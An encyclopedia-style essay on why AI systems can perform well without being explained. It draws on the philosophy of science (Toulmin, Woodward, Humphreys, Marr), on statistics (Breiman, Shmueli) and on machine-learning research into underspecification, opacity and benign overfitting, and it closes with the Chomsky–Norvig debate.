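# Explanation and performance in AI systems: why a system can work well without being explained

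## What it means to explain a result rather than reproduce it

A system can produce correct results even when nobody can say how it reaches them or why they are correct. Artificial intelligence has made this common. Trained models predict protein shapes, sort medical images, win board games and prove theorems, but their builders often cannot say what a given output is based on. The question of how much this matters predates computing. Philosophers of science have long treated predicting an event and explaining it as separate achievements, and they often illustrate the difference with ancient astronomy.

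In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used ancient astronomy to distinguish prediction from explanation. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from tables and arithmetic. They had noticed, for instance, that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, so anyone with good records could tell when to watch for one. They had no theory of what made the moon go dark. The Ionian thinkers, Greeks who lived on the Aegean coast of what is now Turkey, had many theories but could forecast almost nothing. Anaximander, for example, held that the sun and moon were openings in great wheels of fire and that an eclipse happened when an opening became blocked.

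Toulmin returned to the contrast with June Goodfield in *The Fabric of the Heavens*, a history of astronomy and dynamics. In a passage reproduced in Science 2.0's *Prediction vs understanding*, they credit the Babylonians with very accurate forecasts, which left eclipses and the backward loops of the planets "no more intelligible than before". A Babylonian could picture the planets however he pleased, because the tables did not depend on it. According to a companion post, *Why Greeks were theorists*, the Greeks stayed relatively bad at astronomical prediction for a long time. Hipparchus and Ptolemy eventually drew on the Babylonian records, and Toulmin and Goodfield point out that a speculative theory of the heavens needed such records because only the observed motions could test it.

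The Babylonian tables had good *performance*, which is how well a system's outputs meet a standard, such as accuracy, games won or theorems proved, regardless of how the system works inside. They did not provide an *explanation*, which is an account of why or how something happens and what would have happened under different conditions. An accurate description is not necessarily an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining anything about its development or behaviour.

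*Understanding* is a person's grasp of an explanation that lets them answer new what-if questions and apply the idea to new cases. A student who can only recite the explanation does not yet understand it. Everyday usage is looser. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, in *Scientific understanding* (2025), separates grasping the meaning somebody intended, interpreting a thing as having a meaning, and grasping the nature of a thing. Babylonian scribes, who read eclipses as omens, understood them in the second sense but did not grasp their nature.

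### Woodward's test

The what-if clause in the definition of explanation comes from the American philosopher James Woodward. He was reacting to Carl Hempel's view that to explain something is to deduce it from a law of nature together with the conditions that held at the time. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, works through a textbook case, the electric field around a long, straight wire with positive charge spread evenly along it. The textbook treats the wire as a row of tiny point charges, applies Coulomb's law (which gives the field of a point charge) to each, and adds up the contributions. The result is

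$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ a constant of nature.

Hempel would call this derivation an explanation because a law entails the result. For Woodward, it is explanatory because we can use it to answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. It shows how the field would change if someone added charge, moved further away, or bent the wire into a ring or a coil, and that swapping copper for iron would change nothing. A deduction can meet Hempel's standard but fail Woodward's. In a case that Woodward takes from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills, nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, and therefore he does not become pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

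Now compare a tide table with a theory of tides. The table lists the times and heights of high water at one port, and a good one is accurate to within a few centimetres in calm weather. Suppose somebody asks what the tides would be like if the moon were half as far away. The table has no row for that. The theory does have an answer: tides arise because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on its centre, and that difference in pull is roughly

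$$\frac{2GMr}{d^3}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the moon's mass, $r$ the earth's radius and $d$ the distance between the two bodies. Halve $d$ and the pull that raises the tide grows eightfold. Take the moon away entirely and a smaller tide remains, because the sun exerts the same kind of pull at a little under half the strength, and high water would then keep to the clock instead of arriving some fifty minutes later each day.

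The theory of tides alone is still a poor guide to when a ship can leave a particular quay, because the height of the water there depends heavily on the shape of the coast and the seabed. Forecasters make accurate predictions by fitting the heights to years of readings from a gauge at the port. Even with both available, scientists need the fitted record for forecasting and the theory for questions that can't be answered from the record.

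A tide table can answer some what-if questions, such as how high the water would have been had I come at six o'clock instead of noon, but these change only when somebody looks at the water, not what moves it. Woodward rules out such cases by counting only the what-if questions that an *intervention* would settle. His example is a barometer, which falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. In one sense, there would have been no storm had the barometer not fallen, yet changing its reading by hand neither causes nor prevents a storm. To test whether X explains Y, an intervention must be the only source of the change in X, must affect Y only through X, and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. It doesn't have to be something a person could do, so the question about the moon's distance is still a fair one even though nobody can move the moon.

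He also requires the generalisation in an explanation to be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold during the intervention. Coulomb's law meets this requirement because it still holds when someone bends the wire. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and it stays true in any weather, but adding a penny to the pocket makes it false.

The same distinction applies to regression, a statistical method from which much of machine learning developed. An equation might relate a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it received. Researchers can use that equation to summarise a pattern in their data or to claim that water makes plants taller, and the equation looks the same in both cases. Woodward thinks the difference is that the causal claim holds only if the relation would still hold when somebody changed the amount of water. A good fit to the data cannot establish whether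 it would.

Woodward considers the ability to answer a range of such questions both necessary and sufficient for explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the "new mechanists", who think an explanation should also identify the parts of a system and the steps by which they produce the outcome. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery, and so what would happen if the patient did not take it, without revealing how the drug works. Carl Craver even faults the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse because it did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes the channels in the cell membrane. Critics answer that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. An AI model that correctly forecast the results of interventions but exposed no intermediate steps would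 explain something by Woodward's standard, but would offer at best a sketch of an explanation by Craver's.

Interventionist accounts of explanation are hard to apply to mathematics, because nobody can intervene on a number. Woodward's paper assumes that all explanation is causal in some broad sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that interventionists need not deny that other kinds exist.

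### Understanding the system and understanding the world

When people say that nobody understands an AI model, they may mean that nobody knows how the model works, or that it has not helped anyone learn why the phenomenon it predicts occurs. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report a matching pair of terms from Srećković and colleagues. A *process explanation* is an account of what led a model to a particular prediction, and a *phenomenon explanation* is an account of why the predicted phenomenon occurs.

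A person can understand how a system makes its predictions without understanding why the predicted events happen. The Babylonian scribe who calculated an eclipse date knew every step of the calculation and could teach it to an apprentice, but the method did not explain why the moon goes dark.

Arguably, we can also learn about the world from a system whose workings remain obscure. An old question about the mind is whether a creature could acquire an abstract category such as "chair" from experience, using only general-purpose machinery. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple filters, show that it could, because they do so with parts that resemble, in a generic way, those of the mammalian visual cortex. If he is right, we have learned something about brains. To draw this lesson we need to know the general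 design of the networks, but not why a given network labelled a given picture a chair.

Buijsman and Durán are more cautious. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, and networks perform worse than people on unfamiliar cases. These differences leave open whether the networks show how brains actually form concepts or only one way they could.

The two aims interact, which is probably why people confuse them. Srećković and colleagues argue that failing to understand a model gets in the way of understanding the world, because the model's opacity hides the correlations it uses and scientists cannot design experiments to see which are causal. Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting what a model relies on to what drives the real phenomenon.

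Understanding the system also comes in degrees. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* distinguishes understanding a single decision from understanding the model that produced it, and treats them as levels of the same kind of understanding. A parole officer who wants to know why a model rated one prisoner as high-risk doesn't need a computer scientist's expertise. The officer usually gets a *post hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after the fact, often using a simpler approximation of the model.

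### Opacity

The difficulty of understanding a system is usually called *opacity*. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who developed it for computer simulations. In his definition, as quoted by Buijsman and Durán, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

By this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The same program may be clear to its author, opaque to the doctor who uses it, and opaque to the author too ten years later. Nor is any type of model always opaque or always transparent. Páez cites Zachary Lipton's observation that a deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The word "all" in the definition makes transparency very hard to achieve.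 The words "epistemically relevant" make it easier, but Humphreys's definition does not specify by how much. The temperature of the chip is presumably irrelevant to whether a forecast deserves belief, but it is much harder to say whether each weight in a network is relevant.

Humphreys also has a stronger notion, which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. The largest networks have trillions of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to read one trillion. Such a network is essentially opaque to humans if every weight counts as relevant, but it may not be if some shorter description captures everything relevant. Essential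 opacity is a weaker claim than cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts that some truth requires, because a person might easily follow each step of a computation but not live long enough to finish it.

Later writers have tried to specify which elements are unknown. Ratti counts Kathleen Creel's and Florian Boge's papers among the landmarks on this question. The hypothetical example of a neural network that learns to forecast a port's tides from its gauge readings helps to keep their distinctions apart.

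Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), asks what somebody might know about a program and finds three things:

- The algorithm. For the tide network, this would be the rule by which it gets from last week's readings to tomorrow's high water.
- The way the code realises that algorithm. An engineer might know which lines of the program carry out which part of the job.
- The particular run. On Tuesday the program ran on a certain machine with certain data, and perhaps a faulty gauge or a hardware error spoiled the result.

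An engineer may know exactly how a neural network executes each operation and still have no idea what forecasting rule its trained weights implement. The operations are fairly easy to follow in the code because they are mostly multiplication and addition.

*Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (Boge, 2022) separates two things people may not know about a network's learning. With the tide network, they may not know *how* it learned, meaning how millions of small adjustments led to its particular weights. They may also not know *what* it learned, meaning which features of the readings drive the forecast and whether any of them corresponds to the phase of the moon. A conventional simulation can be very hard to follow, but scientists wrote its equations and know what the variables stand for. With a deep network, they may also not know which features it uses or what those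 features represent.

In Ratti's example from psychiatry, specialists used to choose by hand which features of a brain scan a model should use, such as cortical thickness, and could defend the choice by the standards of their field. A deep network constructs its own features, and it is difficult to say what they are or whether a psychiatrist would accept them. The practical danger is that a network may learn a *shortcut*, such as sorting images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that happens to be in the picture. Developers cannot easily foresee this if they do not know what the network has learned. Humphreys concluded from such aspects of machine learning that humans may be losing control of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic because scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of the process that Humphreys neglects.

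Making a system transparent would only partly help to explain its results. The Babylonians understood how their method worked, but it didn't explain the results it gave. Similarly, someone who extracted the tide network's complete forecasting rule might find a very elaborate tide table, which would predict the tides without explaining them.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who grasps a partly false explanation of a network or of the tides understands anything.

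Páez reports that the standard reason for holding that whatever does the explaining must be true is that, otherwise, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as an explanation, as would the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Kareem Khalifa argues that philosophers can restate everything that matters about scientific understanding in terms of explanations and what it takes to know them. If he is right, a requirement that explanations be true also applies to understanding.

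The view that understanding requires truth is hard to reconcile with scientific practice. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet physicists use the law to understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it. Catherine Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and considers them indispensable to scientific understanding. Henk de Regt, in *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?*, argues that scientists frequently gain understanding from models that look highly unrealistic or outright fictional, so either understanding does not require truth, or scientists understand much less than we thought. He takes the first option. He regards understanding as the skill of using a theory to work out how something will behave, and he thinks this skill requires a theory that scientists find intelligible. A middle group,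 whom Páez calls moderate factivists, requires only that the central claims be true and allows peripheral ones to be false.

One objection to De Regt's view is that an astronomer who used Ptolemy's epicycles with skill would seem to have understood the planets. Woodward's test may be more discriminating. The ideal gas law gives nearly right answers about what would happen if someone heated or squeezed the gas, at least at modest pressures, and physicists know roughly where it stops working. Epicycles predict the position of Mars well, but they can't be used to work out how Mars would move if the sun were lighter. Both are false, but only the gas law is approximately right about how changing one relevant factor would affect another. This won't satisfy a strict realist, and it leaves open how many answers have to be right and how accurate they have to be.

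The same dispute arises over post hoc explanations of AI models, because a simple approximation of a complicated network is bound to be false of it in places. Páez sides with Elgin and argues that such approximations can still give people indirect access to facts about the network that they could not otherwise discern. A moderate factivist would want to know whether the falsehoods are peripheral. To check, one would change the inputs and see whether the network's output changes as the approximation predicts. An approximation that matches the network only on the cases used to build it reproduces results without explaining them, as the tide table does.

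## Why training produces performance without an explanation

In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his profession. Statisticians in the first assume that the data were generated in a certain way, write this as an equation, and use the data to estimate the numbers in it. Those in the second treat the process that generated the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts well from the inputs. Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he urged them to make more use of the second. Machine learning mostly belongs to the second, so the people who train the hypothetical tide network, for example, don't have to assume anything about the moon.

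### Training scores only the outputs

The tide network starts with random weights. Given a week of gauge readings, it might forecast a high water of 4.1 metres when the gauge went on to record 4.3. A *loss function* turns the error into a penalty, such as the square of the difference, which here is 0.04. The training algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

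$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is one weight, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this step over a great many examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how developers then test the network on data that they kept out of training. They accept it if it does well, and otherwise they change the settings and train again.

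The weights affect the loss only through the forecasts. Suppose one network computes something like the phase of the moon, while another compares the week's readings with stored readings from similar weeks. If both make the same forecasts, they have the same loss, so the algorithm does not favor the one that a person could follow. Developers can add a penalty for some other property, such as large weights, but to reward readability they would first have to express it as a number.

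Researchers select methods in much the same way. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how benchmarks, standard tasks with a fixed scoring rule, let researchers refine whatever raises the score and discard the rest. Better performance used to require a better algorithm, which took expertise and understanding to design. Developers can now often improve a system by adding data and computing power, with fairly predictable gains, but explaining the system remains a separate and less certain project.

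People also tend to use training where they cannot state the rule themselves. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) asks the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats using only the pixel values of a photograph. Almost anyone can sort the photographs, but nobody knows how to write the function. The paper gives this difficulty as the reason people invented deep learning.

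### Many models with the same score

Even if one of the possible models captured the real mechanism, a good score would not show which one. Breiman called this problem the "Rashomon" effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. His example was a regression that uses the best five of thirty variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and several of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while leading to different conclusions about which variables matter.

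D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. In its early days, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

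$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The two curves are indistinguishable at first, but if nobody intervenes, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, and found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which they had started the search.

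They then tested the same idea on full-sized networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All 50 scored about 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no use for predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

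A medical example showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random seed used in their last stage of training. They performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on photographs from a new camera type. Only 287 photographs came from the new type, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to account for the extra variation.

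Underspecification differs from the shortcuts that Ratti worries about, although the two often occur together. A shortcut sometimes improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Since the ink recorded a doctor's judgement, a network that ignored it would have done worse on the test. With underspecification, the right and wrong models score equally well on the test, so chance can decide which one the developers get.

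It is less clear how much the models differ internally. Simon and colleagues review evidence that large networks often develop similar internal representations despite different seeds, architectures or even kinds of data. In one experiment, image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If this is general, there may be fewer distinct solutions than Breiman's example suggests. But the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and small networks trained on the same arithmetic task can solve it with different algorithms. Even networks that are alike in most respects may behave differently on images from a new camera.

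### Numbers without assigned meanings

In the epidemic model, a person chose $\beta$ and $D$ and knows what each stands for. Nobody assigns a meaning to a weight in a neural network. Its position doesn't give it one either, because an engineer could swap any two units in a typical layer, along with their connections, without changing the network's output for any input. A feature that matters to the forecast may depend on many weights, and each of those weights may contribute to many features.

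Nguyen compares this with the natural sciences, where the basic objects have properties that scientists can name. An electron has mass and spin, and a molecule has a chemical formula. A network represents an image as a long list of numbers, which specifies a point in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and the directions in that space have no labels. Researchers also often don't know at what level to look for an explanation. A biologist can usually say whether a question concerns molecules, cells or whole organisms. A surprising output from a network might be due to particular units, the interaction of several layers, the course of training or the data, and researchers have no systematic way to separate these causes.

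Developers can see all of this. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every update, and they consider complexity, rather than hidden parts, the main obstacle to a theory. Stein and Raidl use the term *learning opacity* for the lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, which is close to Boge's question of how a network learned. They similarly trace this opacity to three properties that networks share with complex systems in nature.

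Training is opaque partly because its outcome is sensitive to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which changing only the parameters of the distribution used to draw the random starting weights changed the error on test data by up to 12 percentage points. The course of training is also sensitive to the training data. Feedback adds to the opacity, because the update to each weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others and affects their updates at the next step, so no simple chain of causes leads from the data to a particular weight. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. That seems plausible for the path of each individual weight, but it is less obvious for the coarser regularities that a theory might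 describe, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

### An unfinished theory

People could perhaps accept not knowing what a network has learned if they knew why training produces networks that work on new data. A classical theory answers this question for simpler models. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this theory with a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango at the Groningen market will be good. The shopper plots the mangoes already eaten by colour and softness, then draws a line between the good and the bad. The theory concerns the gap between the line's error on those mangoes and its error on future ones.

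The size of the gap depends on the *capacity* of the class of models, roughly how flexibly they can fit any possible set of examples. Straight lines have low capacity because they cannot separate most arbitrary arrangements of good and bad mangoes. If a straight line does separate a large sample, the shopper has reason to expect it to work on the next mango. A curve that may wiggle without limit can separate any arrangement, so its success on the sample is little evidence that it will work on the next one. The theory's main theorem is that, with enough data, the gap is probably small for every model in the class at once, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as the capacity shrinks.

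Modern networks have so much capacity that these guarantees become vacuous. Many fit their training data perfectly, a warning sign in classical statistics, and still do well on new data. Researchers call this *benign overfitting* or *benign interpolation*. In a related finding, *double descent*, error on new data first falls as a network grows, then rises sharply around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again.

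The usual explanation for why trained networks succeed on new data is that many networks fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm happens to favour the simplest of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap. The classical theorem links success on new data to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts rely on a property of the individual network, such as having small weights, and no comparable theorem connects that property to success on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling this property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like an established principle.

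Mathematicians have results for special cases. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a theorem about benign overfitting in linear regression with more adjustable numbers than data points. Among all the equations that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest coefficients can predict nearly as well as possible, provided that the inputs vary together in a certain way. But the theorem depends on that condition, and linear regression is far simpler than a deep network. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) uses methods from statistical physics to derive double descent as a phase transition in the training process, comparable to water freezing.

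Neither phenomenon seems to be universal. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two uses of the same simple kind of network. The error shows the expected double descent when the network predicts a number. When the network serves as a diffusion model, which generates images or other data by removing noise step by step, the error instead falls and then rises as the model becomes more complex, much like the pattern in classical textbooks. An explanation of why very large networks succeed at one task therefore may not apply to another.

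Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about the theory as a whole. They acknowledge that the field still lacks a unified framework but point to several partial successes. With one theory, engineers can find a good learning rate on a small network and carry it over to a much larger one. Empirical *scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as developers add data, computing power or weights, although no theory can yet reliably predict from first principles how steeply it will fall. Their ten open problems include the simplicity question. Researchers have precisely described a preference for simple functions only in very specific settings.

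Even a complete theory of this kind might not reveal what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they look to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the algorithm inside a trained network, to help answer them.

### When a false model predicts better

One might still hope that the model with the best predictions is at least the closest to the truth. The statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that it need not be. She distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses data to test a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which uses data to forecast new observations. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

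$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the error that would remain even if the analyst knew the true equation exactly. Bias is the systematic error that comes from using the wrong equation. Variance comes from estimating the equation from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different estimates. An analyst who wants an explanation tries above all to remove bias, while one who wants forecasts cares only about the total error and may accept some bias to get a larger reduction in variance.

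A small regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the truth is

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has variance 4, $b_2$ is 0.3, and the two inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. An analyst has 20 observations. If she fits the true equation, she has two coefficients to estimate, and each adds $4/20 = 0.2$ to the expected error, averaged over the inputs in her sample. If she wrongly leaves out $x_2$, she saves one of these additions but incurs a squared bias of $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

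$$\text{true equation: } 4 + 2\left(\tfrac{4}{20}\right) = 4.40$$

$$\text{without } x_2\text{: } 4 + \tfrac{4}{20} + 0.09 = 4.29$$

The false model predicts better. With so few observations, her estimate of $b_2$ would typically be off by about 0.45, which is more than the coefficient itself, so she does less damage by treating it as zero. In general, with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, leaving out $x_2$ helps when

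$$b_2^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations. More data reverses the ranking because the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, while $b_2$ stays the same. Here the true equation takes the lead at 45 observations. With 100, its expected error is 4.08, against 4.13 for the false one.

Shmueli's general version of this condition also covers correlated inputs. Correlation makes it harder for the true equation to predict better than the false model, because $x_1$ then carries much of the information in $x_2$. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 in the sample, the analyst would need 234 observations before the true equation predicted better.

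If somebody intervened to raise $x_2$ by 10 units, $y$ would rise by 3 on average, but the false model predicts no change because it omits $x_2$. Choosing the true equation would not make the analyst's answer reliable either, because data can be good enough for a forecast but not for an explanation. With 20 observations and normally distributed noise, she would get even the sign of $b_2$ wrong about one time in four.

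Shmueli's argument establishes only that a lower error does not show that a model is closer to the truth. It does not establish that large networks predict well because they are false. In the example, more data favours the truth, and developers often have a great deal of data. But the analyst also had the true equation among her options, whereas nobody has a true equation for recognising dogs. The better predictor is not always the simpler one either, and Shmueli quotes Breiman's remark that predictive models are sometimes more complex "in order to capture small nuances".

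### Whether accuracy has to cost interpretability

The causes described so far explain why training *need not* produce a readable model. Many people make the stronger claim that accurate models have to be hard to read. Breiman thought that accuracy generally required more complex methods. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the necessary trade-off a myth. She reproduces a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, and notes that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on any data.

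Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It is calculated from more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns, produced three rules that used only age and the number of past crimes, and according to Rudin they predicted new arrests just as accurately. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys are wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error.

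Rudin also argues that a readable model can lead to better accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. They made larger gains by then reprocessing the data, which a contest on a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

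Underspecification gives her argument some support. If many models achieve nearly the same score, some may be readable, and developers could find one by looking. D'Amour and colleagues similarly suggest that developers can often impose other desirable properties without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. But even a large set of good models might not contain one that a person could follow.

The COMPAS result is limited too. The tie between three rules and 130 factors may mean that the available records contain little else that helps to predict arrests, in which case a more complex model could not have done better. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, past convictions or blood pressure. She finds that simple models often do about as well as deep networks on such data, where people have already done much of the interpretation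 by choosing the columns.

Pixels, sound and raw text don't come with such columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She claims only that developers can build some forms of it into a vision model without losing accuracy, not that a person could read the whole model. Her examples do not show that a readable model could match a large language model.

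A readable model does not necessarily explain the behaviour it predicts, either. A judge can follow all three rules without learning why people reoffend, or whether a job or a drug treatment programme would have made a difference.

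## The view that reproducing a performance does not explain it

Some researchers hold that a program that does a job well adds little to science unless someone can say what the job consists of and why the program's method works. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made this argument when most AI programs were still written by hand and few worked well.

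### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*, divides the solution to an information-processing problem into a theory of the computation, which explains what a system computes and why, and an algorithm, which specifies how. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define it and prove things about it without mentioning any machine. A computer can carry it out with the fast Fourier transform algorithm, and an optical device can do it with light. The choice between these methods depends on the hardware, and finding a faster algorithm does not add to our understanding of Fourier analysis.

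A problem has what Marr calls a *Type 1* theory when researchers can state what a system computes separately from the algorithm it uses. He regards such a theory as a lasting result, like a theorem, because nobody has to work it out again. The theory has to do more than name the goal. "Take the opponent's king" defines the aim of chess, but it hardly describes the problem a player has to solve.

Some problems may not have a Type 1 theory. If many processes act at once, their interaction may be "its own simplest description", which Marr calls a *Type 2* theory. He suggested protein folding as an example. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape while many forces act on it. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most interactions are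 crucial at some stage. In 1977, the most promising work simulated the chain in detail until it settled. Decades later, AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes from known examples.

According to Marr, researchers can't be sure that a problem lacks a Type 1 theory just because they have failed to find one. A large program that works may contain the key idea, buried under a "mound of small administrative decisions" that its author had to make to get it running. Marr thought performance mattered most for programs without a clean theory, since working might be their only virtue. The key idea would be harder to find in a trained network, because training set the weights and there is no author to ask about them.

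Marr also complained about programs that merely mimic people, such as ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum himself had come to see it as mimicry. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished between three kinds of programs: those meant to perform a task, those meant to simulate how humans perform it, and those meant to serve as a theory of how humans perform it.

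Arithmetic can illustrate Weizenbaum's distinction between performance, simulation and theory. A pocket calculator only has to perform, which means getting the sum right. A program that slows down on long sums and forgets to carry about as often as a ten-year-old is a simulation. It becomes a theory when its author says which parts correspond to something in the child, such as a limited memory for carried digits, and which only make the program run. This might not change the code, so the program's output can't show whether it is a theory.

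Marr gives an example from vision of mimicry misleading researchers. Simple operations on the frequencies in an image reproduce several visual illusions, and many vision researchers took this as a clue to how people see. Marr thought it was a poor clue because the same operations are nearly useless for the main job of vision, working out what is in front of the eyes.

### Chomsky and Norvig

Marr thought that the linguist Noam Chomsky was looking for a Type 1 theory of English syntax, one that describes what a speaker knows but not how the brain uses that knowledge. In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn to statistical learning from huge amounts of data. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that the field had adopted a notion of success "novel in the history of science", namely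 "approximating unanalyzed data".

He imagined somebody studying bees by filming swarms at length and analysing the tapes statistically. This would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but they wouldn't care, because prediction isn't their aim. They run experiments instead, such as having bees fly to an island to find out whether they leave an odour trail. Similarly, enough film of the leaves blowing outside his office window would yield better forecasts than anyone in the physics department could make, but physicists study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist. In Woodward's terms, the island experiment is an intervention, presumably because bees can't lay a trail across water, while the film only records what bees do anyway.

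Chomsky accepted some uses of statistics. In the 1950s he had suggested that listeners could find word boundaries by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang, a former student at MIT, later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It does much better when combined with the constraint that a word has a peak of stress. Chomsky said that all the successes he knew of combined statistics with a property of language like this one.

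The best-known reply is *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* by Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google. Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the sole measure of science, but counts it as "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. He also points out that physicists use models with numbers estimated from data, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which contains a constant they can get only from experiments. The ideal gas law, he adds, is statistical but still gives insight. Norvig concludes that Chomsky's real target is the second of Breiman's two cultures, whose members do not claim that their models match the process in nature.

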